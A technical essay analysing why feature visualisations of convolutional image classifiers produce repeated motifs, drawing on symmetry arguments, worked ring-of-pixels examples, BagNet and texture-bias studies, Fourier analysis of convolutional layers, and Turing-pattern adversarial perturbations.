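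An optimiser that preserves symmetry can get stuck at a very low-scoring image. Suppose we use the filter 1, −1 again, with no bias, and maximise the sum of squared activations, as in the layer objective. On a flat image every activation is zero, so the score is zero, the lowest possible value. The gradient is also zero, so gradient ascent never changes the image. *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* (2019) gives the general result: if no small symmetric change to a symmetric point affects the objective to first order, then no small change of any kind does. Getting a tiled image from a tiled starting image would therefore be little evidence of which images activate the network most strongly.

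Exact shift-invariance cannot explain the repeated ostrich heads in the class images of Simonyan and colleagues, which are some of the earliest evidence of repeating motifs. They started gradient ascent from an image of zeros, and an exactly shift-invariant class score would have kept that image uniform. They got recognisable animals and objects instead, so their class score must have depended on position, probably through the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

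Most feature visualisations start from random noise, which breaks the symmetry. No shift except zero leaves a noise image unchanged, so gradient ascent has no shift symmetry to preserve. Shifting the noise still shifts the finished image by the same amount. Every shifted version of white noise is as likely as the original, so over many runs a motif is equally likely to appear anywhere, even though no single image has to be symmetric. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) draws the same distinction in general terms, noting that a rule that assigns a set of outputs to each input can respect a symmetry even when the individual outputs don't. A thousand runs would satisfy the symmetry whether each ended with one lighthouse or seven, as long as the positions were spread evenly over the canvas across runs.

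(The equation for a single step also makes a prediction about jitter. If the objective were exactly shift-invariant, then shifting the image, taking a step and shifting it back would give exactly the same result as taking the step without the shift. Jitter would do nothing, so its effect on checkerboards must come from departures from exact equivariance.)

One experiment complicates the claim that noise breaks the symmetry. Elbaz and colleagues trained small networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and made the networks exactly invariant by averaging their outputs over a few transformations of the image. They averaged over a left-right reflection, a group of four transformations that included vertical reflection, or the eight rotations and reflections of a square. They then tried to recover the training digits by optimising images from random noise, using activation maximisation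 and another method. The recovered images were often close to symmetric, like a digit overlaid on its own mirror image, and the results got worse with larger groups. The optimisation seemed to restore much of the symmetry that the random start had broken.

This is perhaps the best evidence that an invariant objective pulls individual images towards symmetry, but the setup was quite different from feature visualisation. The networks were fully connected apart from the averaging, the largest group had eight elements, and none of the transformations was a shift. Elbaz and colleagues also say they don't know why it happens. If the same pull existed for shifts and continued to the end, the result would be the average over all shifts, which is again a flat image. If it stopped partway, the object could appear several times, because the image would be blended with a few shifted copies of itself.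 The copies would be identical, though, and would probably look faint and overlaid.

### The neuron objective

The argument fails one step earlier for the neuron objective, which isn't shift-invariant because the activation at one fixed position generally changes when the image shifts. The layers are still shift-equivariant, so choosing another position gives the same best image, shifted. A uniform starting image no longer stays uniform, because the gradient changes only the pixels in one receptive field.

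Comparing neuron and channel objectives can't isolate the effect of shift-invariance, because the objectives differ in two ways. The channel objective is shift-invariant, and it also counts activations at every position instead of one. If the channel images repeat and the neuron images don't, either difference could be responsible.

The channel's highest activation, used in the counterexample above, separates the effect of shift-invariance from that of summing, because it is shift-invariant but only one position contributes to its value. It can be maximised by choosing any position and maximising the neuron there. With the same penalty on pixel values, its best images are therefore exactly the best images of the single neurons at all positions. Making the neuron objective shift-invariant this way adds shifted versions of the same picture to the set of best images, but changes nothing within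 the picture. If repetition appears with the sum and not with the maximum, the summing must be the cause.

Images can also repeat when the objective is not exactly shift-invariant. The ostrich heads and Mahendran and Vedaldi's spoonbills both came from optimising through fully connected layers. Training could plausibly have made those layers roughly invariant, but an image with a single object can still maximise a roughly invariant objective, just as it can an exactly invariant one.

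### What the hypothesis needs besides symmetry

Shift-equivariance implies that a second lighthouse with the same surroundings activates a channel as strongly as the first, wherever it is in the image. This makes repetition possible, but concluding that the image will repeat requires three further premises.

An extra copy of a motif has to raise the objective by more than the loss it causes. The loss may come from a larger penalty, or from lower contrast in the copies already there, as in the ring with a bias of −3. Objectives that sum over positions often favour extra copies, but whether they do also depends on the features.

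The copies must also stay separate rather than merge into a continuous texture or a flat colour, as they do with the filter 1, 1. This requires either a non-tileable feature, like the eyes in Herdt and Maass's generator, or something else that sets a distance between the copies.

Finally, the optimiser has to reach such an image from its starting noise. The noise must contain faint traces of the motif in several places, and a copy growing in one place must not suppress the others. Gradient ascent can stop at an image with several copies even when a single, better-formed object would score higher, so the optimiser could produce repetition that the objective doesn't favour.

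Weight sharing doesn't guarantee any of the three. In the ring of eight pixels, changing the bias from 0 to −3 removed three of the four copies without changing the weight sharing.

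## Why many copies can score higher than one

Whether a second lighthouse raises the score depends on how the network and the objective combine activations from different parts of the image. In the simplest case, they add the activations, so two lighthouses far enough apart score twice as much as one.

### Regions that score independently

Take a channel objective $a$ in a layer whose receptive fields are much smaller than the image. Let $x$ be an image and $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ changes to it, such as lighthouses painted in different places, so far apart that no receptive field contains pixels from two of them. Each neuron then responds to at most one change, so

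$$a\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) - a(x) = \sum_i \big[a(x + \delta_i) - a(x)\big].$$

If $x$ is blank and the changes are shifted copies of one lighthouse, weight sharing makes every term on the right equal, so $n$ copies raise the objective $n$ times as much as one. The gains would still add up without weight sharing in a locally connected network, which has small receptive fields but separate weights at each position. However, the pattern that raises the objective most might differ between positions.

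This calculation puts no limit on contrast. If the total contrast is fixed, adding a copy weakens the ones already there. We can see the effect on the ring of eight pixels. The filter is again 1, −1, followed by ReLU, but the norm of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) must now be 1.

| Image | Pixels | Neuron objective, first position | Channel objective |
|---|---|---|---|
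| One pair | 0.71 −0.71 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Alternating | 0.35 −0.35 0.35 −0.35 0.35 −0.35 0.35 −0.35 | 0.71 | 2.83 |

The neuron objective depends on only two pixels, so any contrast elsewhere is wasted, and the single pair, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, scores highest. The alternating image spreads the same contrast over four pairs. Each has half the amplitude of the single pair and produces half the activation, but the channel objective counts all four, so the alternating image scores higher.

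The reversal depends on ReLU. Without it, the channel objective would be zero for every image, because summing the outputs around the ring adds each pixel once and subtracts it once. In the alternating image, the outputs where a dark pixel precedes a light one are −0.71. These would exactly cancel the positive outputs, but ReLU sets them to zero.

### Sharing a fixed contrast

The ring has room for only four pairs. To see how the trade-off works in a larger image, suppose that a motif activates one neuron of the channel and that a single copy with amplitude 1 uses up the whole norm. If $n$ separate copies share the norm equally, each has amplitude $1/\sqrt{n}$, because the squares must still add up to 1. When activation is proportional to amplitude, the total is

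$$n \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}.$$

Four copies then score twice as much as one, and the total keeps growing until the image is full. The results differ for other kinds of response. In the table, the threshold response is the amplitude minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative, and the cubic response is the amplitude cubed.

| Copies | Amplitude of each | Proportional | Threshold of 0.2 | Cubic |
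|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 2.45 | 1.25 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

With the threshold, six copies score highest. Sixteen do no better than one, and at twenty-five every copy is too faint to pass it. For a general threshold $t$, the total is $\sqrt{n} - tn$, which peaks near $n = 1/(4t^2)$. One copy beats two once $t$ exceeds $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41. This happened in the ring with a bias of −3, where a single copy scored highest. The strongest possible activation before the bias was 4, so the threshold was 0.75 of the maximum.

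With the cubic response, one copy is always best. More generally, if activation grows as the power $p$ of amplitude, the total is $n^{1 - p/2}$, so copies win for powers below 2 and a single copy wins for powers above 2. (At exactly 2, the power in the layer objective, the number of copies makes no difference as long as they stay apart.)

Of the three, the cubic response is the least like a standard convolutional network. In a stack of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling layers with no biases, activations are exactly proportional to the contrast of the image, so halving the contrast halves every activation. Biases add thresholds. A neuron that fires only when a beak, an eye and a neck all appear together could well have a high threshold, and its channel would then score highest with fewer, stronger copies than a channel for shiny green skin would.

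Limiting each pixel to values between −1 and 1, with no limit on the norm, changes the result more than any of this. On the ring, one pair now scores 2 and four pairs score 8. Adding a copy doesn't reduce the contrast of the others, so every copy can have full contrast, and the total is proportional to $n$ whether the response is proportional, thresholded or cubic. A single copy can score highest only if adding more copies weakens the response to each one.

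Penalties don't make the copies compete either. If the optimiser subtracts a multiple of the squared pixel values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, the penalty adds up over separate copies just as the activations do. If one copy adds more activation than penalty, ten copies add ten times the difference. The same is true of total variation, provided the copies sit on a flat background. A fixed norm is less common in practice, although MACO imposes one by fixing the image's Fourier magnitudes, whose squares determine the sum of the squared pixel values. The usual regularisers therefore leave the advantage of copies largely intact, which is consistent with the repeated lighthouses that appeared under several of them.

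Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, listed "copies of common motifs without global structure" among the ways gradient ascent raises an activation. Even when some pixels already show the main object, the gradient for the others is generally not zero, so gradient ascent changes those pixels too, for a small gain in activation. Their remedy included setting the faintest pixels to zero. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a step of gradient ascent both intensifies the ostriches already in the image and draws fragments of new ones, and the gradient does not separate these two effects.

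### One object or several

The two columns of the ring table suggest why the images of Nguyen and colleagues tended to show one centred object for neurons in convolutional layers and several objects for neurons in fully connected layers. Nguyen and colleagues credited this observation to Yosinski and colleagues, whose text is vaguer. It describes a large increase in variation between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, based on hand-picked images from four runs per channel.

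Maximising a convolutional neuron at a fixed position corresponds to the neuron objective on the ring, where contrast outside one small region does not raise the score. A neuron in a fully connected layer is also a single neuron, but its input comes from the whole image. In AlexNet, the first fully connected layer receives a 6 × 6 grid of positions with 256 channels. A neuron there can have positive weights for the same feature at many positions, and maximising it is then much like maximising a channel objective.

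The convolutional images' smaller area could also explain the contrast, but the difference in area depends on the layer. In the early layers, the receptive field is a small fraction of the image. By the receptive-field formula, a neuron in AlexNet's last convolutional layer covers 163 of the 227 pixels in each direction, about half the image's area. The area therefore only doubles from that layer to the first fully connected layer, so limited area seems a weak explanation for any sharp change between these two layers.

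Small filters may also be why the single object is in the centre. In a stack of two layers with filters three pixels wide, the middle pixel of the receptive field can reach the neuron by three routes and the outermost pixels by one each, so contrast in the middle will usually affect the neuron more. Optimising the channel objective for the same convolutional channels, on a canvas of the same size, would test whether repetition comes from adding activations across positions or from having more room on the canvas. If several objects appear, the addition is responsible.

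### Removing copies from evolved images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) directly tested whether extra copies raise a network's output. It used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that AlexNet assigned to an ImageNet class with high confidence. The algorithm repeatedly picked an image from a collection, mutated it at random, and kept the result if AlexNet gave it a higher confidence for any class than it had given any earlier image. Many of the resulting images repeated one pattern, as in the grid of buttons in the image for "remote control".

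The repetition could have come from the way the algorithm stored the images. Each image was a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour, using functions such as sines and Gaussians. A sine of the vertical coordinate repeats from top to bottom, and a Gaussian of the horizontal coordinate makes the left half mirror the right. A single mutation can add a row of buttons. This encoding would produce repeating images even if repetition had no effect on the classifier's score, so the copies were not evidence about the classifier.

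Nguyen and colleagues therefore removed some of the repeated elements by hand and measured the network's confidence again. It fell slightly in many of the images, which suggests that the extra copies had been raising it and that the encoding was not the only reason they appeared.

The small drop is hard to interpret because confidence is a probability, so near 100% it changes little even when the evidence changes a lot. A fall from 99.99% to 99% is less than one percentage point, but it halves the log-odds from 9.2 to 4.6. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the class and the probability of everything else.) A small drop is also expected if the evidence from many copies adds up, since removing one of twenty buttons removes about a twentieth of their evidence.

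The experiment is more relevant to feature visualisation than most, since it concerns the class output of a standard convolutional network and images far from any photograph. But it used evolution instead of gradient ascent, measured the probability after the softmax, and reported the result only for "many images", with no count of those whose confidence stayed the same or rose. It supports the premise that repetition can raise the score, but doesn't show how often this happens.

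### Parts or whole objects

Nguyen and colleagues concluded from the removal experiment that networks tend to learn low-level and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects. They argued that a network that had learned what a whole fox looks like should give a lower score to an image with many pairs of fox ears, because natural images almost never look like that.

Within two years, the same three researchers had adopted nearly the opposite view. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues, who included all three, used better regularisers and produced optimised images with long-range structure, including beetles more than 100 pixels across. They took this to mean that even if a classifier might be able to recognise a jaguar from its spots alone, the network's weights encode the spots and, to some extent, the four legs as well. A year later, Nguyen and colleagues went further and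 wrote that networks trained on labelled photographs learn the global structure, details and context of objects.

The main evidence for the 2016 conclusion was that optimisation starting from averaged photographs produced coherent images. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that the averages supply some global structure, but some of their results suggest that the network supplied the rest. When they optimised the ostrich output from an average of photographs mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, they still got ostriches. However, starting from averages did not eliminate repeated fragments, and an optimisation started from a single ordinary photograph of ostriches ended with more than one ostrich.

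In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues returned to the bell pepper example but left open whether the network had learned the whole pepper or only its parts.

The two conclusions are more compatible than they look, because a network can contain a lot of information about whole foxes and still give a higher score to an image with extra ears. Training on photographs does little to make extra ears lower the score, since hardly any photograph of another class has five pairs of them. The 2014 argument depends on the assumption that a network that has learned an object's structure will penalise departures from it, but ordinary classification doesn't require that. Repetition depends on whether parts in different places affect one another's contribution to the score.

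### Networks that only add up local evidence

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a classifier that ignores where local features appear in an image. It is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, which limits the receptive fields in the last convolutional layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. At every position, the network calculates how strongly that small patch indicates each class, and the class score is the average over all positions. The name comes from older "bag-of-features" methods, which counted local features regardless of their position.

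For a BagNet, the addition formula holds exactly for the class score whenever the changes are further apart than the patch size. Brendel and Bethge give the example of an image containing only five unconnected wheels, which would carry more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. Gradient ascent on such a network can therefore raise the "bike" score by covering the image with wheels.

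BagNets were surprisingly accurate. With patches 33 pixels wide, their top five predictions included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Many ImageNet classes can evidently be recognised from small local features. BagNets recognised the tench, a fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera.

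Although a classifier can work this way, ordinary ones may not. In VGG-16, a neuron in the last convolutional layer has a theoretical receptive field 196 pixels wide, which is most of a 224-pixel image, so distant parts of the image could interact. To measure how much they do, Brendel and Bethge replaced patches of a photograph with their average colour. They compared the effect of masking many patches together with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. In VGG-16 the two agreed closely for patches larger than about 30 pixels, which means there was little interaction over longer distances. There was more long-distance interaction in deeper and more accurate networks.

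VGG-16 also classified scrambled photographs well. An algorithm rearranged the local features of each photograph while keeping their statistics, often until people could no longer recognise the object. VGG-16's accuracy was 90.1% on the clean photographs and 79.4% on the scrambled versions.

So in VGG-16, and presumably in AlexNet and its relatives, the independence that lets extra copies raise the score comes from what the network learned as well as from its small filters. The masking test used only photographs with pieces missing, and distant parts might interact more strongly in an optimised image full of heads. The removal experiment partly addresses this, since extra copies still raised the score in images that were nothing like photographs.

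### Texture and arrangement

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by texture or by shape, using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

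Their definition of texture included repeated objects. They treated a picture of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", and some of their texture sources for man-made objects were pictures of this kind. If a network classifies rows of bottles as "bottle" with high confidence, its feature visualisation for that class would probably show rows of bottles.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the images were unfair because the texture covered the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up local evidence over positions, so the larger area provided more evidence for the texture class. On this view, part of the measured preference for texture came from the amount of texture in the images. Adding up evidence over positions is also why many copies of a motif can score higher than one in a feature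 visualisation.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted global shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape too, and a smoothing filter removed texture.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture removed |
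|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% |

In a 224-pixel image, the coarser grid's pieces are about 75 pixels wide and the finer grid's about 37. The basic ResNet-50 was robust to misplacing the large pieces but not the small ones. It seems to depend on intact parts of intermediate size, and much less on how they fit together. The repeating motifs in many feature visualisations fit this description fairly well, since the heads are recognisable but the bodies are missing or somewhere else.

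There are limits to this reading. People also did well with the large pieces shuffled, and nobody would conclude that people don't know what a whole dog looks like. And if MobileNet's clusters of ladybirds come from indifference to layout, one would expect a MobileNet to be good at handling shuffled images. MobileNetV3 kept less of its accuracy than any of the other 11 networks in the comparison under both kinds of shuffling. (Shuffling also cuts through parts, which may be what hurt it, and Zhu and Cangelosi may have used a different version.)

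*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out a further problem with measuring texture bias. The shape score of Geirhos and colleagues is a ratio, so a network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all of ImageNet's classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of the mixed images and the texture in 21%. With cleaner images, made to show only a shape or only a texture, the averages were 46% for shape and 63% for texture. These networks can evidently use both, and a single number for their "bias" is little help in predicting whether a second copy would raise a score.

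Training can change the balance without changing the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape score rose from 22% to 81%, although its weight sharing was unchanged. Local evidence was also much less useful on the repainted images. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had the correct class among its top five predictions for 10.0% of them, compared with 70.0% of ordinary photographs. This suggests that feature visualisations of the retrained ResNet-50 might contain fewer copies.

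More recent evidence makes that prediction doubtful. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated sets of 16 square patches that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, for example a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit only if it names both correctly. A network that only added up evidence from the patches would give the same answer for both arrangements, so it could never succeed. The test therefore measures almost directly what matters for repetition, and BagNets performed near chance on it, as expected.

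A network can prefer shape to texture without being sensitive to how parts are arranged. Training on repainted images greatly increased other networks' preference for shape but hardly improved their scores. The outline of an ear is a shape, but it is local, so a network that relies on such outlines could still give a high score to an image full of ears.

Among the 86 models that Doshi and colleagues tested, the highest scores came from transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information among all of them. But not all transformers scored highly. One trained on ImageNet labels identified both objects in 24% of the pairs, while another of the same size, trained to match images with text, identified both in 78%, although their ImageNet accuracies were almost equal. If independent local evidence is an important cause of repetition, the second model's class images should contain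 fewer copies than the first's.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that several recent transformers contain enough information about shape to separate an object from its background even when the textures are random. The experiment used a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations. A probe can show that a network represents an object's outline, but a second outline beside it might still raise the network's class score.

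## Why shift-equivariant linear maps favour waves

Linearity and shift-equivariance together come close to making an image repeat, though shift-invariance alone is not enough. In a convolutional layer with wrap-around borders and no ReLU or bias, one of the inputs that produce the largest output for a given input norm is a wave running across the whole image. This is true of every filter, trained or untrained. It is the most favourable case for the architectural explanation, because the repetition follows from weight sharing and training only determines which wave it is.

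### Circulant matrices

A linear layer multiplies the list of pixels by a matrix. For the filter 1, −1 on a ring of four pixels, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1\\ -1 & 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Every shift-equivariant linear map on a ring has a circulant matrix.

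On a ring of $N$ pixels, a wave with $k$ crests is $x[m] = e^{2\pi i k m/N}$ in complex notation, and its real part is a cosine. A filter $w$ turns it into

$$\sum_j w[j]\,e^{2\pi i k(m+j)/N} = \Big(\sum_j w[j]\,e^{2\pi i k j/N}\Big)\,e^{2\pi i k m/N} = W(k)\,x[m].$$

The output is the same wave multiplied by a number $W(k)$ that doesn't depend on position. The absolute value of this number, $|W(k)|$, is the gain, the factor by which the layer strengthens or weakens the wave.

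Any image is a sum of waves, and the squared norms of waves with different numbers of crests simply add up. If $p_k$ is the share of an image's squared norm that comes from waves with $k$ crests, then an image of norm 1 produces an output $h$ with

$$\|h\|^2 = \sum_k |W(k)|^2\, p_k .$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the squared gains, so it can't exceed the largest of them. An image reaches this maximum when all its contrast is in the wave with the largest gain. The gains are the singular values of the matrix, and the waves can serve as its singular vectors.

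*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) proves the corresponding result for two-dimensional layers with many channels. The waves are then the Fourier modes of the image. For a colour image, the best input has the same frequency in red, green and blue, but its strength and offset may differ between them, so it looks like coloured stripes.

For a layer without ReLU, $\|h\|^2$ is the layer objective. On the ring of eight pixels, the filter 1, −1 gives these scores to waves of norm 1:

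| Crests around the ring | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer objective | 0 | 0.59 | 2 | 3.41 | 4 |

The alternating image is the wave with four crests, so it scores 4. A single pair, 0.71 and −0.71 on an otherwise blank ring, produces the outputs −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71, whose squares add up to 3. The pair scores lower because it spreads its contrast over all the frequencies, including those that the filter barely amplifies.

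But ReLU removes this advantage by setting the negative outputs to zero. Both images then score 2, the highest score possible for an image of norm 1. The theorem also shows only that a wave can be a best input, and other inputs may do equally well. For example, a filter with a single weight of 1 copies its input, so a single bright pixel has the same gain of 1 as every wave.

### Stacks, strides and borders

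*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) extends the result from one layer to networks without activation functions. If every layer has stride 1, a wave keeps its frequency through each layer and therefore through the whole stack. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, changes the gains but preserves the waves' frequencies. After training, normalisation layers rescale each channel by a fixed amount, so they can merge with the convolution before them.

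Strides complicate the result. A layer with stride $s$ keeps one output in every $s$, and some waves then become indistinguishable. For example, a flat image and an alternating one both look constant if one sees only every second pixel. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that the best input can then be a mixture of waves whose numbers of crests differ by multiples of $N/s$. In one dimension, such a mixture has the form

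$$\sum_l p_l\, e^{2\pi i (k + lN/s)m/N} = e^{2\pi i k m/N} \sum_l p_l\, e^{2\pi i l m/s}.$$

The last sum repeats every $s$ pixels and can have any shape within that distance. The best input is therefore a small motif repeated every $s$ pixels, with a wave gradually changing its strength and appearance from copy to copy. Strides therefore lend some support to the architectural explanation, since they let a linear network respond more strongly to a repeated motif than to a plain stripe. But in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where the strides multiply to 16, the motif would be only 16 pixels wide, which is enough for an eye but not for most of the heads in published images. Its spacing would also match that of the artefacts that strides produce.

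Strides can also remove the preference for repetition. With stride 2, the filter 1, −1 compares the first pixel on the ring with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. A single pair inside one of these windows scores 2, the same as the alternating image.

Average pooling is a strided convolution, so the result applies to it. Max pooling is not linear, and Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that it mixes waves of different frequencies.

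Real layers do not wrap around. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that with zero padding the matrix is no longer circulant, so the Fourier argument does not hold exactly. The change is often mild. If we cut the ring open and put zeros beyond both ends, the best image for the filter 1, −1 still alternates, but its contrast fades towards the ends and it scores 3.88 instead of 4.

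A more serious weakness comes from the size of the filters. Tsuzuku and Sato trained 3 × 3 filters to respond as strongly as possible to one wave in a 32 × 32 image, and found that they also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency. These waves can add up to a patch of stripes that fades out on both sides, so the layer will respond to a patch almost as strongly as to a full wave. For the filter 1, −1 on a long ring, $L$ alternating pixels on a blank background score $4 - 2/L$, so a patch of twenty pixels scores 3.9, compared with 4 for a full wave. The layer objective therefore strongly favours drawing some stripes but only weakly favours covering the whole image with them.

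### ReLU and the channel objective

For a layer without ReLU, the channel objective doesn't favour waves, because their light and dark parts cancel in the sum. Most published feature visualisations use the channel objective, so the theorem about linear layers doesn't apply to them directly.

A single ReLU brings the waves back. Suppose the filter's weights add up to zero, as in many edge detectors, and there is no bias. The outputs $h$ before ReLU then also add up to zero, so the positive ones make up exactly half of the total absolute value. For an image of norm 1, with $G$ as the largest gain,

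$$\sum_m \max(0, h[m]) = \tfrac12 \sum_m |h[m]| \;\le\; \tfrac12\sqrt{N}\,\|h\| \;\le\; \tfrac12\sqrt{N}\,G .$$

On the ring, the limit is $\tfrac12 \cdot \sqrt 8 \cdot 2 = 2.83$, which is exactly the alternating image's score. In general, the wave with the largest gain reaches at least $2\sqrt2/\pi$ of the limit, or about 90%, if its crests are suitably placed. No image can therefore score more than about 11% higher than the best wave.

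With the most commonly used objective, an image-wide wave is close to optimal whatever the weights of such a filter. This is perhaps the strongest result that follows from the architecture alone. But the derivation covers only one layer with no bias. A bias of −3 was enough to make a single pair the best image on the ring, and in a deep network each layer's ReLUs change the next layer's input.

### Waves added to photographs

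Tsuzuku and Sato tested whether trained networks, which also contain ReLUs and biases, are still unusually sensitive to waves. They added a faint wave to photographs and counted how often the network's predicted class changed. On ImageNet, the same wave, applied to every photograph and network, changed 38.7% of a ResNet-50's predictions and 49.7% of a VGG-16's. Random noise with the same limit on the change to each pixel changed 8.5% and 11.5%, respectively.

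To find out whether this sensitivity comes from the architecture, they repeated the test with a multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network, that had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. They trained it and several convolutional networks on five collections of small images. The convolutional networks mostly had clusters of frequencies that changed many predictions, except on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The perceptron usually had no such clusters and was more resistant to waves.

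Tsuzuku and Sato take this as support for their analysis, and the result is in the direction the architectural explanation predicts. However, the perceptron lacks small receptive fields and depth as well as weight sharing, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. It also applies only indirectly to feature visualisation, because a wave that changes how a network classifies a photograph isn't necessarily the image that maximises a channel.

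The filters, and hence training, determine which waves a network favours; the theorem does not. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compares the same convolutional architecture trained in different ways. After ordinary training, the network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adding noise to the training images made it much less sensitive to high ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) reports that the preferred frequencies also depend on the dataset and the architecture. A vision transformer, which is not a convolutional network, had preferred frequencies too, so such preferences are not unique to convolutional networks.

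### Turing patterns

Some adversarial perturbations look much more like feature visualisations than a plain wave does. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) computed faint patterns that change a chosen layer's activations as much as possible across a batch of photographs. Such a pattern is called a universal perturbation if it often changes the predicted class when added to almost any photograph. The patterns contained regular, edge-like structures, and Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that several looked surprisingly similar to the images Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had made for an early, edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet. They compared the images by eye, but the two objectives are related, since both use the derivatives of a hidden layer to find pixels that alter its activations. The perturbation objective is closest to the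 layer objective, because it includes changes in every neuron of the layer.

Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata*, noticed a different resemblance, to the stripes and spots on animal skins. In 1952, Alan Turing proposed that two chemicals that react with each other and spread through a tissue could turn a uniform state into such patterns, now called Turing patterns. The spacing depends on the reactions and on how fast the chemicals spread, and nothing in the tissue marks where a stripe should go.

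A much simpler process also produces them. In a cellular automaton that Young proposed in 1984, every cell of a grid is either on or off. Each cell adds up its near neighbours with a positive weight and its more distant neighbours with a negative one, and turns on if the total is positive. The weights add up to zero. Writing on as $+1$ and off as $-1$, the rule is to convolve and then take the sign:

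$$n_{t+1} = \operatorname{sign}(Y \star n_t),$$

where $Y$ is the filter of weights and $\star$ denotes convolution.

A ring of twelve cells is enough to show how a shift-equivariant linear map favours waves. Each cell gives weight 4 to itself and its immediate neighbours, and weight −3 to the cells two and three places away.

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | + − + + − − − + − − + − |
| 1 | − + + + − − + + + − − + |
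| 2 | + + + + − − + + + − − − |
| 3 | + + + − − − + + + − − − |

The row stops changing after the third step. The disorderly first row has become two identical, evenly spaced blocks. The filter amplifies the wave with two crests more than any other wave on this ring, and the blocks in the final row have the same spacing as those crests.

However, the rule does not always fill the ring. If we start with a single block of three + cells and set all the others to −, the row does not change, because the cells far from the block have a total of zero and remain off. The same filter, applied at every position, can therefore end with one copy or two, depending on the starting row.

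### From a network to an automaton

Tursynbek and colleagues argue that the method of Khrulkov and Oseledets approximately runs such an automaton. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the chosen layer, the matrix of derivatives of its activations with respect to the pixels. In the version they analyse, each update of the pattern $\varepsilon$ is

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{\text{photographs}} J^{\mathsf T} J\,\varepsilon_t\Big).$$

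The sign appears because every pixel has the same limit on its magnitude, and the best pattern sets every pixel to that limit, either positive or negative. We still need to show that multiplying by the sum of the $J^{\mathsf T}J$ matrices is approximately a convolution.

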